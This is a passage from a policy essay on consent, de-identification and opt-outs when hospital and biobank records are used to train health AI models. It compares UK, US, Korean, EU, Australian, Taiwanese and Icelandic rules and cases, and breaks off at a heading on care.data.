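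The researchers did not seek new consent. Their ethics statement cites the written consent that volunteers gave when they joined, years before anyone had built a model of this kind. Some of the training data came from GP records, which UK Biobank held for about 45% of volunteers at the time, according to *Data-driven identification of predictive risk biomarkers for subgroups of osteoarthritis*. In *Consolidated Biobank questions* (2026), medConfidential disputes the legal basis for collecting those records. UK Biobank replies that the Information Commissioner's Office confirmed in writing that its process was legitimate.

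Barn explains that UK Biobank's legal basis for processing data is legitimate interests and the public interest in health and research, rather than consent. Consent is the ethical basis for taking part, and it also allows doctors to release confidential records. AI training might therefore comply with the GDPR even if the old consent form does not cover it.

There is a good case that the form covers it. Predicting disease falls within research to improve prevention and diagnosis, and volunteers agreed not to choose between types of research. AI was also not new to UK Biobank in 2025. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a member of the House of Lords described leading a project about ten years earlier that used data from some 100,000 participants to develop algorithms to detect an irregular heartbeat.

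The opposing argument concerns what happens after training. In discussing withdrawal, the leaflet referred to analyses "already done", a phrase that suits a published table better than a model that can assess new patients for years. Delphi-2M can also generate artificial health histories. Shmatko and colleagues found that these resembled the training data no more closely than real histories from other volunteers did. This reduces the concern about copying individuals but leaves open what the model may be used for. They suggest that such models could inform health services, insurers and policymakers, mainly through forecasts for whole groups. A volunteer who remembered the leaflet's assurance about insurers might object even if no personal record left UK Biobank.

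The reasonable-person test in the American rule does not bind UK Biobank, but it is useful for judging which uses broad consent covers. A volunteer in 2008 would probably have expected researchers to use computers to predict disease, but would have had little reason to expect their data to train a general chatbot. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* makes a similar distinction. It permits researchers to train models, bars them from feeding volunteers' data into public generative AI, and restricts the sharing of trained models that could reproduce individual records. Selling a model like Delphi-2M to insurers falls between these cases, and the consent form does not settle whether it is allowed.

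### Asking again

A regulator has taken a stricter view of the same consent form. UK Biobank asked the Human Tissue Authority whether volunteers' original consent was enough for it to use tissue samples stored with their medical records. The authority thought further consent might be necessary, because the form did not mention such tissue and about half of the volunteers surveyed did not realise their records might include it. By that reasoning, training a model might also need new consent.

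Many volunteers, however, do not want to be asked. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 focus groups in which 94 of them discussed the tissue question. Participants generally saw further requests as unnecessary and thought that UK Biobank should make the decisions. The groups probably attracted its more committed supporters, and a UK Biobank employee attended each one. But *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* found similar attitudes in interviews with members of another cohort, Generation Scotland. Of the 24 people interviewed, 22 remembered few details of what they had agreed to, yet felt sure that the process had been sound. People who trust an institution in this way rely on it to notice when a new use would surprise them.

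With dynamic consent, participants themselves use an online account to see proposed projects, choose which to allow and change their minds later. The CHRIS study in northern Italy, which has about 13,000 participants, has used it since 2011. For the readmission model, former patients could allow the hospital's own research and refuse the company's product.

The weakness is that many people stop answering. When UK Biobank emailed a mental health questionnaire to about 339,000 volunteers in 2016, 46% completed it, and those who did tended to be better educated, better off and healthier than the rest. More people might answer a consent request, since it takes less time than a questionnaire. But Thompson and colleagues also ended up with a skewed sample, even though they gave priority to older, poorer and less educated volunteers. Of their 94 participants, 65 had been to college or university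 and 90 were white.

Anyone running a dynamic consent system must therefore decide how to treat people who don't respond. Excluding them means the model is trained mostly on data from healthy graduates, while including them turns dynamic consent into an opt-out system. medConfidential wants UK Biobank to ask all its members for fresh consent when it next recruits, but the original volunteers are now about 56 to 89 years old. Some have died and others can no longer consent, and their records are the most important ones for dementia research.

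A compromise is to keep broad consent and ask again only when something important changes. *Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement* proposes this for South Korea's national biodata project, with new consent or a notification for highly sensitive data, commercial applications or major changes in use. The hospital group could likewise ask again before the company turns a research model into a product. But it would have to ask before training begins, because under biobanks' current withdrawal rules, a later refusal does not remove the patient's data from the model.

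## Removing identities as a route around consent

If the hospital group removes identities from its records before the company sees them, it may not need patients' consent. The legal effect depends on the country. In the United States, the health privacy law no longer covers records treated this way. In South Korea, they remain personal data, but researchers may use them without consent. In the EU, the same file can be personal data for the hospital but not for the company.

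### Three legal designs

The simpler of HIPAA's two de-identification methods is to delete the 18 listed identifiers, as in the de-identified version of Ruth Adler's record. The list also covers device serial numbers, internet addresses and full-face photographs. The hospital must also put everyone aged 90 or over into a single group. For a readmission model, the loss of dates matters most. The hospital can count the days between two stays before it deletes the dates, but the company can't tell whether a patient came in during a flu epidemic.

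The other method, expert determination, can preserve more detail. Someone with statistical training must conclude and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even with other reasonably available information. HHS has set no numerical limit for that risk. The expert might let the hospital keep dates if it shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. The hospital chooses the expert, and no authority has to approve the result.

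Once either method has been applied, the hospital can sell the data at any price. The company that buys it can use it for any purpose, and HIPAA does not forbid the company from trying to identify patients. California has closed part of this gap by requiring contracts for the sale or licensing of de-identified patient data to prohibit re-identification.

HIPAA also has a halfway category, the limited data set, which lacks names and other direct identifiers but can include dates and postcodes. HIPAA still protects this data. The recipient may use it only for research, public health or running health services, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the people in the data.

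Since August 2020, organisations in South Korea have been able to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest. Korean law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, so the company could probably build its readmission model this way. Pseudonymisation is a condition of the Korean permission. Min's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* contrasts this with the EU, where an organisation must first find a legal basis and pseudonymisation only helps to justify it.

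Because the data remains personal, the company would still have to keep it secure and store any identifying information separately. Deliberately re-identifying a person is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Only a body designated by the authorities may combine pseudonymised data from different organisations. Patients, however, lose several of their usual rights over the data, and they cannot stop the company from pseudonymising it in the first place. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against customers who had asked SK Telecom, a phone company, not to pseudonymise their data. In 2026 Korea enacted an exemption for AI training in addition to this rule.

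The EU's design comes from a dispute that followed the failure of Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, an auditing firm. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

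The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) rejects the idea that pseudonymised data is personal "in all cases and for every person". Pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data may then not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board, which had sent pseudonymised comments to Deloitte, still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte. That duty arose when the Board collected the comments, and the Board could identify who wrote them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

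Under the ruling, the hospital group in the readmission project keeps all its duties, including telling patients who will receive their data. The company might have none, but only if it has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify patients. Lacking the list of codes is not enough, because other ways of identifying people count too, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Deloitte was unusually well placed to meet this condition. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the SRB had filtered, sorted and generalised the comments, and Deloitte could not even tell whether one person or several had made a given comment. A hospital record with a birth date and a series of admissions contains far more that could identify the patient.

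### The Council's pseudonymisation article

The European Commission wanted to write this relative test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. EDRi welcomed the member states' decision to drop both proposals from their first draft.

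In the mandate of October 2026, the governments left the definition unchanged but added an Article 25a on pseudonymisation. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If that party passed the data to someone who can identify them, it would again be processing personal data. A firm that processes data on someone else's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

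Part of what the Commission wanted has therefore returned by another route. Oddly, under the article, the company would have to follow the GDPR if the hospital group hired it to train a model on the group's behalf, but might not if it took the same coded records and trained the model for its own business. Under the rule on passing data on, the GDPR might also apply again after training if the model had memorised parts of the records and the company sold it to the hospital that holds the originals, although the mandate was not obviously written with that case in mind.

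Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the June draft, argues that an article on pseudonymisation cannot settle when the GDPR applies. That criticism still has some merit, because under Article 25a the company would judge for itself whether it can identify anyone. A regulator that doubted the company's conclusion would have to investigate before knowing whether it had authority over the company.

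| | United States | South Korea | EU after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Remove 18 identifiers, or obtain an expert's finding of very small risk | Pseudonymise | Pseudonymise so that the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone |
| Status of the data | Outside HIPAA | Personal | Personal for the hospital, possibly not for the recipient |
| Use without consent | Any purpose | Statistics, scientific research, public-interest records | Any purpose, if the data is not personal for the recipient |
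| Re-identification by the recipient | HIPAA does not forbid it | A crime | Makes the data personal again |

### Why removing names is not enough

All three designs depend on how hard it is to recognise a person in a record without a name. This can be easier than it looks. A study might have 500,000 participants, born over a 30-year period and recruited at 22 sites. These figures roughly match UK Biobank, whose de-identified records were later offered for sale online. Month and year of birth, sex and site give 15,840 possible combinations (360 × 2 × 22), so on average about 32 people share each one.

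Suppose that a colleague of one participant also knows that she was in hospital in a particular month. If 1 person in 200 has a hospital admission in any given month, an average of 0.16 other people in her group would also match, so there is about an 85% chance that she is the only match. The colleague could then read everything else in her record, perhaps including a psychiatric diagnosis she has never mentioned at work.

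This calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over months, sexes and sites, that admissions are independent of all three, and that the colleague knows she took part and has every fact right. In real data, more people share each combination at a large site and fewer at a small one. Older people also go into hospital more often, and if the admission rate were 1 in 50, the chance of a single match would fall to about 53%. One more known fact, such as the reason for the admission, would raise it again.

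Less precise data helps a great deal:

| What the colleague knows | Dates by month | Dates by year |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date, sex and site | About 32 people match | About 379 people match |
| The same, plus one hospital admission | 0.16 others expected | About 22 others expected |

The American list's rule of reducing dates to years is therefore sound. But a long medical history can undo the benefit, because each additional event an outsider knows about reduces the number of matching records. Records that follow people for decades are hard to anonymize because they contain so much detail, which also makes them valuable for research and AI training.

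### The Australian Medicare release

In August 2016, Australia's health department published billing records for a tenth of the population, about 2.9 million people, on the government's open data website. The records covered medical services back to 1984 and prescriptions back to 2003. To make people harder to identify, the department encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, gave only the year of birth, shifted the dates by up to two weeks and removed some rare services.

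Within weeks, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, found that they could reverse the encryption of the doctors' numbers. They told the department, which took the data offline. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), they showed that they could also single out some patients' records without breaking any encryption, using facts that are often public, such as the dates of an operation or of children's births. They found unique matches for seven well-known Australians, including members of parliament and a footballer.

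A unique match in this dataset did not prove identity, because the dataset covered only one in ten Australians. A record that fitted a politician could in principle belong to a stranger with the same history. The researchers acknowledged this, but a coincidence became less likely as more facts matched. Someone who already knew that a person was in the sample would have had much less doubt.

The government responded to the first discovery partly with a bill, in October 2016, that would have made it a crime to re-identify government data that an agency had de-identified and published, with up to two years in prison. The offence would have applied from the day after the government announced the plan. Researchers objected that the bill would deter people from finding and reporting such flaws. Parliament never passed it. In 2018 the privacy commissioner found that the department had breached the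 Privacy Act, and the department gave the commissioner a binding undertaking to improve its procedures.

Taking the file offline did not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. Giving data to a single company differs from publishing it mainly because a contract can require the company to delete the records, and a court can enforce that requirement. The Medicare release is therefore weaker evidence against the readmission project than it first appears.

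### Two AI cases

The closest real counterpart to the readmission project led to a lawsuit in Chicago. Google and several universities used hospital records to train models that predicted deaths, long stays and unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) reported in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* that the readmission model scored about 0.76, while a traditional model scored about 0.70 at one hospital and 0.68 at the other. The University of Chicago's hospital contributed records of adults hospitalized there between 2009 and 2016. It removed direct identifiers but kept the dates of service. It also included doctors' free-text notes, after trying to remove identifying details from them.

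Matt Dinerstein, a patient there in 2015, sued Google and the university in 2019. He argued that Google could identify the patients by combining the dates with location and other data from their phones. He also argued that the licence the university received to use the trained models was payment for the records, which would have made the transfer a sale requiring patients' authorisation.

A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, mainly because Dinerstein had not shown a financial loss that the law would compensate. In July 2023 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, but because he lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. The court treated the risk of identification as speculative because Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified him or anyone else, and Google's agreement with the university prohibited it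 from trying.

No court decided, on evidence, whether those dates and notes made the patients identifiable, or whether a licence to a model counts as payment. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein had to rely on contract and consumer law, and both required harm he could not prove. If a company did identify patients in its own systems, the patients would probably never find out. The ruling leaves them dependent on regulators and on the company keeping its promise.

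In Australia, a regulator did look at the data. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED, a large chain of radiology clinics, gave scans to Annalise.ai to train a model that helps doctors read images. Annalise.ai was then I-MED's joint venture with Harrison.ai, a health AI company. Corrs' *De-identified data and AI* notes that I-MED did not ask the patients or tell them. After journalists reported this in September 2024, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) began preliminary inquiries to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

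The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, describes a much more careful process than the one used for the Medicare release. I-MED used software to find and remove text in the scans, blanked out their upper and lower edges, replaced patient numbers with codes and shifted dates. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from identifying anyone. A few patients' details still got through before the companies found and deleted them. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, examined samples and was satisfied that the data was no longer personal information, so the inquiries ended. She added that she was not endorsing I-MED's practices and could still investigate later.

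I-MED argued that it did not have to notify patients or get their consent because the data was not personal. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that the commissioner accepted that the data had been "sufficiently" de-identified. The Privacy Act applies only to personal data, so it did not cover the questions that had upset people, which were whether patients would have wanted a company to train a product on their scans and what the company could do with the model. I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* describes the project as a way to improve diagnosis. It may well have done so, but patients who disagreed could not refuse.

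### How rare re-identification is

Defenders of de-identification say that researchers have documented very few re-identifications of properly treated data. The best-known support for this is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, who found 14 published attacks on health and other data. On average, the attackers identified about a quarter of the records. But only two of the attacks involved data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those two involved health data. In that attack, researchers tried to match 15,000 American hospital records with commercial data and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%.

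That is good evidence that the American list protects short records against an attacker with ordinary marketing data. Defenders also point out, correctly, that a record can be unique in a dataset without having a name attached. In the example of the 500,000 participants, the colleague already knew about the hospital stay. A stranger with the same file would see thousands of unique records but not know whose they were.

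The claim is weaker when applied to every kind of health data. Whether data was "properly treated" is partly a judgement made afterwards. Australia's health department thought it had treated the Medicare records properly, and the data became an example of bad practice only after three researchers tested it. Published attacks also come almost entirely from academics who want to warn people. A data broker or an insurer that identified patients would have good reason to keep quiet, so the small number of known cases is a poor guide to how many there are.

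Data can also comply with the American list and still identify people through details that are not on it. Latanya Sweeney and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had correctly named a quarter of a small group of participants in a Californian study of household pollution, using data that complied with the list. They matched descriptions of the participants' homes to property records. The group was far too small to give a general rate, but the study shows why having an expert examine the dataset can be safer than relying on a fixed list.

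Training data for AI makes the problem harder because it often consists of images and notes rather than tables. In a 2019 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues used face recognition software to correctly match 83% of 84 volunteers' head scans to their photographs. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it scored 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Neither result means that anyone has identified I-MED's patients, but someone with a named chest X-ray of a patient might be able to match it to an unnamed one. Dates and postcodes can be made less precise without ruining a model, but blurring an X-ray removes the detail the model is supposed to learn from.

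The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for the arrangement the hospital group would probably choose: coded tables with shifted dates, one recipient and a contract that prohibits re-identification. It is weak for a public file that covers decades, and it does not answer Ploug's objection about control in either case. A re-identification rate of 0.013% does not help a former patient who does not want a company to profit from her record, because the company can train and sell its model without learning her name. HIPAA gives her no right to keep her record out of a de-identified dataset, and since the SK Telecom ruling, a patient in Korea cannot stop a hospital from pseudonymising her record.

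## Opt-outs and how many people use them

An opt-out gives a choice to people like the former patient who does not want a company to profit from her record. England has had a national opt-out since May 2018, and about one patient in 18 uses it. But opting out might not keep her record out of the readmission model.

### What England's opt-out covers

Patients can set the National Data Opt-out in the NHS App, online, or by phone, email or post. The NHS stores the choice against the patient's NHS number on the Spine, its central IT system. The choice stays there unless the patient changes it, and remains after the patient dies, according to NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out*.

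Before a hospital releases records for a purpose that the opt-out covers, it must check the patients' NHS numbers against this list. It must then remove the whole record of anyone who has opted out, not just the name or the sensitive parts (NHS Digital, *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document*, 2020). The same rule applies to scans, free text and paper files.

The opt-out mainly blocks one route, which is the release of identifiable records without consent under section 251. Many other uses continue:

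| Use of the record | Does the opt-out block it? |
|---|---|
| Treating the patient | No |
| Research or planning with identifiable records under section 251 | Usually |
| A study that the patient has explicitly agreed to join | No |
| Research or planning with data treated as anonymous | No |
| Controlling infectious disease | No |
| Disclosure that the law requires | No |
| The national cancer and disease registers | No |

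For AI training, the rule on anonymous data matters most. NHS Digital's *What are national data opt-outs?* treats totals and averages as anonymous. It also treats de-identified records of individual patients as anonymous if contracts, access controls and similar measures make re-identification a remote possibility. The hospital group would have to remove everyone who had opted out if it sent identifiable records to the company under section 251, but it could leave them in if it first de-identified the records to this standard.

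Some organisations are stricter than the policy requires. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large database of de-identified GP records, excludes people who have opted out. The opt-out has no effect on records that an organisation has already released, so it comes too late for a model that a company has already trained on them.

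Patients can also register a separate GP opt-out, called a type 1 opt-out, by giving a form to their GP practice. The practice then stops sending out their identifiable information for anything except care. Hospital records are covered only by the national opt-out, which does not stop a practice from sending data to a national NHS body that has a legal power to demand it.

In 2021 the government announced a plan to collect England's GP records in a central database, and many people opted out in response. The number of national opt-outs roughly doubled, but the number of GP opt-outs rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3% of patients, according to the campaign group medConfidential. The group blames NHS England, which it says clearly signposted only the national opt-out. That opt-out alone would not stop a GP practice from sending a patient's records to the database, and few patients could be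 expected to know this.

### What people think they have chosen

The national opt-out rate was 5.62% on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026). The official rate counts living patients registered with a GP in England. Most of the recent growth happened in June 2021, when another 1.34 million people opted out because of the GP database plan, raising the rate from 2.77% (1,683,420 of 60.8 million people) to 4.97%. It reached 5.40% by January 2024 and has not fallen back.

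Far more people believe they have opted out. Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 adults in May 2026, and 27% thought they had. Another 36% did not know they could, and 21% were unsure. The survey covered the whole UK and only people aged 16 or over, so its results are not directly comparable with the official rate. But even if no child in England had opted out, the rate among adults would be only about 7%, so most of the people who think they have opted out are probably wrong.

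That makes some of the survey's other results hard to interpret. Understanding Patient Data describes people who opt out as cautious but not opposed to data use, partly because 42% of respondents who reported opting out support using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. But most of the people who reported opting out probably never did. Men also reported opting out more often than women, while official figures show the opposite.

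The low official rate is therefore weak evidence that the other 94% agree. medConfidential cites polls in which nearly half of respondents said they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the rules. The polls probably overstate how many would do so, since answering a pollster takes less effort than changing a setting. The rate after a good information campaign would probably lie between the two figures, but nobody has run one.

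The government has asked the public what should replace the current system. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports on workshops in which about 100 people spent 18 hours discussing this. They wanted to keep an opt-out for research and have the NHS remind people of their choice. They also wanted one simple place to opt out, where people could make either a single choice or a more detailed one. But 77% would no longer let patients opt out of having their data used to plan and improve services. Around a quarter saw a strong argument for having no opt-out at all, reasoning that people who receive free care owe something in return. In separate interviews, people from marginalised groups, including domestic abuse survivors and transgender people, were much more attached to having a choice.

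The health department was still working on the reform in February 2026, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). If it follows the workshops' advice, whether patients can refuse will depend on whether a use counts as planning or research. A hospital that predicts readmissions to work out how many beds it needs is planning. A company that uses the same records to develop a product is closer to research, so patients could refuse. The workshop participants noticed that planning and research often overlap.

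### The rise in 2026

Opt-outs rose again in 2026, this time because of the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the opt-out does not cover. The platform connects data held in different NHS systems, for example to schedule operations. NHS England awarded the contract in 2023 to a group led by Palantir, an American data company. Campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement.

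In August 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out over the previous four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). About 20,000 had done so when the NHS announced the platform in 2023. Frith attributed the new rise to media interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data. The 2026 increase is about 0.1% of the population, far smaller than the one in 2021.

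The survey somewhat supports his explanation. A third of respondents remembered news stories about Palantir, and 41% of those said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, while 29% said they had not. Stories about UK Biobank had no clear effect like this. However, these are people's own accounts of why they might act, and many respondents may have been mistaken about whether they had already opted out.

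In *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, Smith (2026) petitioned the government for an opt-out that would cover the platform. The government replied that it did not plan one. It argued that hospitals use confidential information on their local versions only for direct care, and that the national version processes no confidential information to which the opt-out would apply. A separate system that prepares data for the national version does handle identifiable records, but under a legal direction, which also puts it outside the opt-out.

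Even the people whose job is to explain how the opt-out relates to the platform find it difficult. The National Data Guardian (2026) published an explanation in June and removed it in July, partly because it "may have caused confusion". By then NHS England had also admitted that its privacy assessment was wrong to mention only NHS staff as having access to identifiable records, because some outside contractors had access too.

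Opting out because of Palantir therefore left a person's data in the platform but removed it from research unrelated to the company. The right to object under the UK GDPR suits such an objection better. It requires an organisation to stop using a person's data unless the organisation can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. *44,000 object to Palantir's NHS data platform, the Guardian reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a campaign in which more than 44,000 people had used this right against the platform by late September. NHS England promised to respond under data protection law.

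Doctors have also used the opt-out as a protest. GP leaders told Pulse that they would keep reminding patients about it until the government gave assurances about the Single Patient Record, a planned national record. But Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026) points out that the government has presented that record as a tool for direct care, to which the opt-out does not apply. The protest may still work, since ministers clearly watch the number of opt-outs, but it leaves researchers with less data.

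### Rates in other countries

Opt-out rates from different countries are easy to quote together and hard to compare, because refusing can mean quite different things.

| System | What refusing stops | Date | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, National Data Opt-out | Some research and planning | 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Living patients registered with a GP |
| England, GP opt-out | Sharing identifiable GP records beyond care | March 2025 | 3.3% | Patients registered with a GP |
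| Australia, My Health Record | Creation of a shared care record | 31 January 2019 | 9.9% | 25,459,544 people eligible for Medicare |
| Germany, electronic patient record | Creation of a shared care record | Early 2025 | About 5% | More than 70 million people with statutory insurance |
| Iceland, Health Sector Database | Transfer of records to a research database | 2003 | About 7% | About 288,000 residents |

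In Australia and Germany, people were refusing a record that doctors would use to treat them. They might have feared hackers, not wanted a new doctor to see an old diagnosis, or seen no benefit. In England, a patient who opts out gets the same care. So Australia's higher rate does not show that Australians object to research more than the English do. Both Australia and Germany let people keep the record and separately refuse its use in research, and those refusals would be the better comparison.

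Iceland's opt-out figure comes closer to measuring opposition to research. Parliament approved the database in 1998, and a private company was to build it, but it never went into operation.

Australia's experience also shows that forecasts of opt-out rates can be unreliable. In its 2017 digital health strategy, the government predicted that 98% of the population would have a record, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Supplementary Submission to ANAO regarding the My Health Record* (2019). About 3% had opted out by September 2018, two months into the opt-out period. After months of public argument and an extended deadline, the total reached 2,517,921, according to iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. The New Daily's *My Health Record opt-outs top 2.5 million* (2019) reports that another 300,000 people had cancelled existing records.

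### How opt-outs distort results

If the people who opt out resembled everyone else, researchers would lose only some precision. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone included, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

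Bias is the bigger concern, because a larger study does not reduce it. For an average, such as the share of people with a disease, the error is:

**bias = p × (mean of those who stay − mean of those who leave)**

Suppose 5.6% of patients opt out, and a disease affects 10% of those who stay and 15% of those who opt out. Among 1,000 patients, about 94 of the 944 who stay have the disease, as do about 8 of the 56 who opt out. The true rate is 10.28%, but researchers see only the patients who stayed and report 10%, which is 0.28 percentage points too low. If 30% opted out, the true rate would be 11.5% and the estimate would be 1.5 points too low.

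At England's current opt-out rate, the error in a national average is therefore usually small. The disease rate among people who opt out would have to differ from everyone else's by about 18 percentage points to make an estimate wrong by one point. Local results are less reliable. At a GP practice where half the patients have opted out, the five-point difference in the example would produce an error of 2.5 points.

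The formula does not cover links between two conditions, which opt-outs can distort in less obvious ways. Suppose that anxiety and a certain cancer are unrelated, and that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, along with 20% of people with only one and 50% of people with both. In the remaining data, the odds of having the cancer would be about a quarter lower for people with anxiety. A researcher might wrongly conclude that anxiety protects against the cancer, because half of the people with both conditions opted out.

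A readmission model would learn such false links along with the real ones. It might also work less well for patients who opted out if they differ from other patients in ways the records do not capture. For example, they might distrust doctors and return to hospital later than they should. The hospital could still use the model in treating them, because the opt-out does not cover their care.

### Who opts out

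Researchers can't check how sick the people who opted out are, because they can't see their records, but they do have some figures on age, sex, ethnicity and place. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reviewed an analysis of hospital outpatients under the system that preceded the national opt-out. Among patients in their 70s, 3.81% had opted out, compared with 2.48% of those in their 20s. The opt-out rate was 4.61% for Black patients, 2.87% for white patients and 1.91% for Asian patients.

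The events of June 2021 changed which age groups opted out most. Before that month, people in their 70s had the highest opt-out rate. By the end of it, people in their 30s did, at 6.37%, and the rate among people in their 40s had more than doubled, from 2.89% to 6.04%. Only 2.77% of people aged 90 or over had opted out. Women opted out more often than men before and after June. Any statistical correction based on the earlier age pattern would have needed updating within weeks.

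Opt-out rates vary little with poverty. Piel and colleagues found slightly lower rates in the most deprived areas in 2017, while Tazare and colleagues found no clear trend in 2021. Rates differ more by place, and in June 2021 they ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham.

Some of the local variation may not reflect patients' choices. In December 2017, 24 GP practices had opt-out rates above 50%, and a few had rates above 90%. Piel and colleagues doubted that so many patients had asked to opt out, and Tazare and colleagues mention analyses suggesting that a few practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential disputes this, pointing out that the NHS wrote to people with an existing opt-out in 2018 and that no evidence emerged of patients being surprised. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence, as it was with UK Biobank's message to its volunteers.

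medConfidential also argues that opt-outs do no material harm to research and that warnings about them are always hypothetical. For national averages, the formula largely supports this. Tazare and colleagues themselves note that the Clinical Practice Research Datalink was still broadly representative by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation in May 2021, when the rate was under 3%. But one of medConfidential's examples does not work. It recalls that the cancer registry predicted disaster from the national opt-out and then survived, but the registry is exempt from the national opt-out, so its survival proves nothing about the effect.

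Tazare and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they treat the damage as impossible to quantify. Nobody can measure it exactly, but researchers can set limits on it by working out how different the people who opted out would have to be to change a result. That difference will often be implausibly large for a common disease studied across the whole country, but it may be plausible for a rare disease, a small ethnic group or a single town.

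### Courts and laws that required a way out

England's opt-out is a policy that the government could change, but in Taiwan a court held that the constitution required an opt-out. Health insurance there is compulsory and covers almost everyone, so nobody can realistically stay out of the insurer's database. In 2012 campaigners asked the insurer to stop giving their records to researchers. The insurer refused, and the campaigners lost their case in the administrative courts.

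In August 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the rule that lets public bodies and academic institutions do research on health data without consent if nobody can identify the people concerned. But it held that the law violated the right to information privacy because it gave people no way to stop these uses of their insurance records. The court gave the legislature three years to create an opt-out and let it define exceptions. If the legislature missed the deadline, people could demand a stop anyway. Taiwan has since legislated for a right to opt out.

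The court thus treated research as important enough to go ahead without asking people first, but not important enough to override everyone who objected. It also did not accept that removing identities made an opt-out unnecessary, whereas England takes that position for data it treats as anonymous.

South Korea's Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in the SK Telecom case. The customers relied on a legal right to make a company stop processing their data temporarily, and two lower courts had agreed with them. The Supreme Court held that this right does not cover pseudonymisation, partly because replacing identifiers lowers the risk to the person. If the customers had won, the Korean exemption for pseudonymised data would in effect have become an opt-out system.

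The European Health Data Space will give patients in every EU country a right to refuse secondary use of their health data, starting in 2029 for most data. They will not have to give a reason, and they can change their minds. Unlike England's opt-out, this one covers pseudonymised records, so the former patient could keep even her coded record out of the readmission model. Countries may override refusals for important public purposes such as research in the public interest, but only for public authorities and organisations working for them. A company developing its own product could not use that exception. A refusal does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, so if the patient objects a week after the company gets its permit, the company can still train on her record.

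## Lawful programmes that lost public trust

Reusing health records can be legal but still unacceptable to patients or to the doctors who keep the records. Since 1998, public bodies in Iceland and England have authorised four large programmes to reuse records without asking patients for consent, and objections stopped all four. The most recent was Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of about 57 million people.

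### Iceland's Health Sector Database

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that allowed one licensed company to collect the coded health records of the whole population. People could opt out but would not be asked for consent. In January 2000 the government gave a 12-year exclusive licence to deCODE genetics, a Reykjavik company that wanted to combine the records with family trees and DNA to find genes linked to disease. deCODE agreed to pay the state 70 million krónur a year, about $1 million at the time, plus a share of its profits.

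Icelandic newspapers debated the bill for most of 1998, and polls suggested that most people supported it. Doctors and scientists objected most strongly. The medical association opposed the bill, and some doctors refused to hand over records without their patients' written consent.

A student brought the legal challenge to keep her dead father's records out of the database. In November 2003 the Supreme Court held that she could object on her own behalf, because his records might reveal hereditary traits that she shared. It also found that the law did not do enough to guarantee the privacy that the constitution required. deCODE never built the database. Research suffered less than it might have, because the company instead recruited volunteers with individual consent, and more than half of the country's adults eventually took part.

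### care.data

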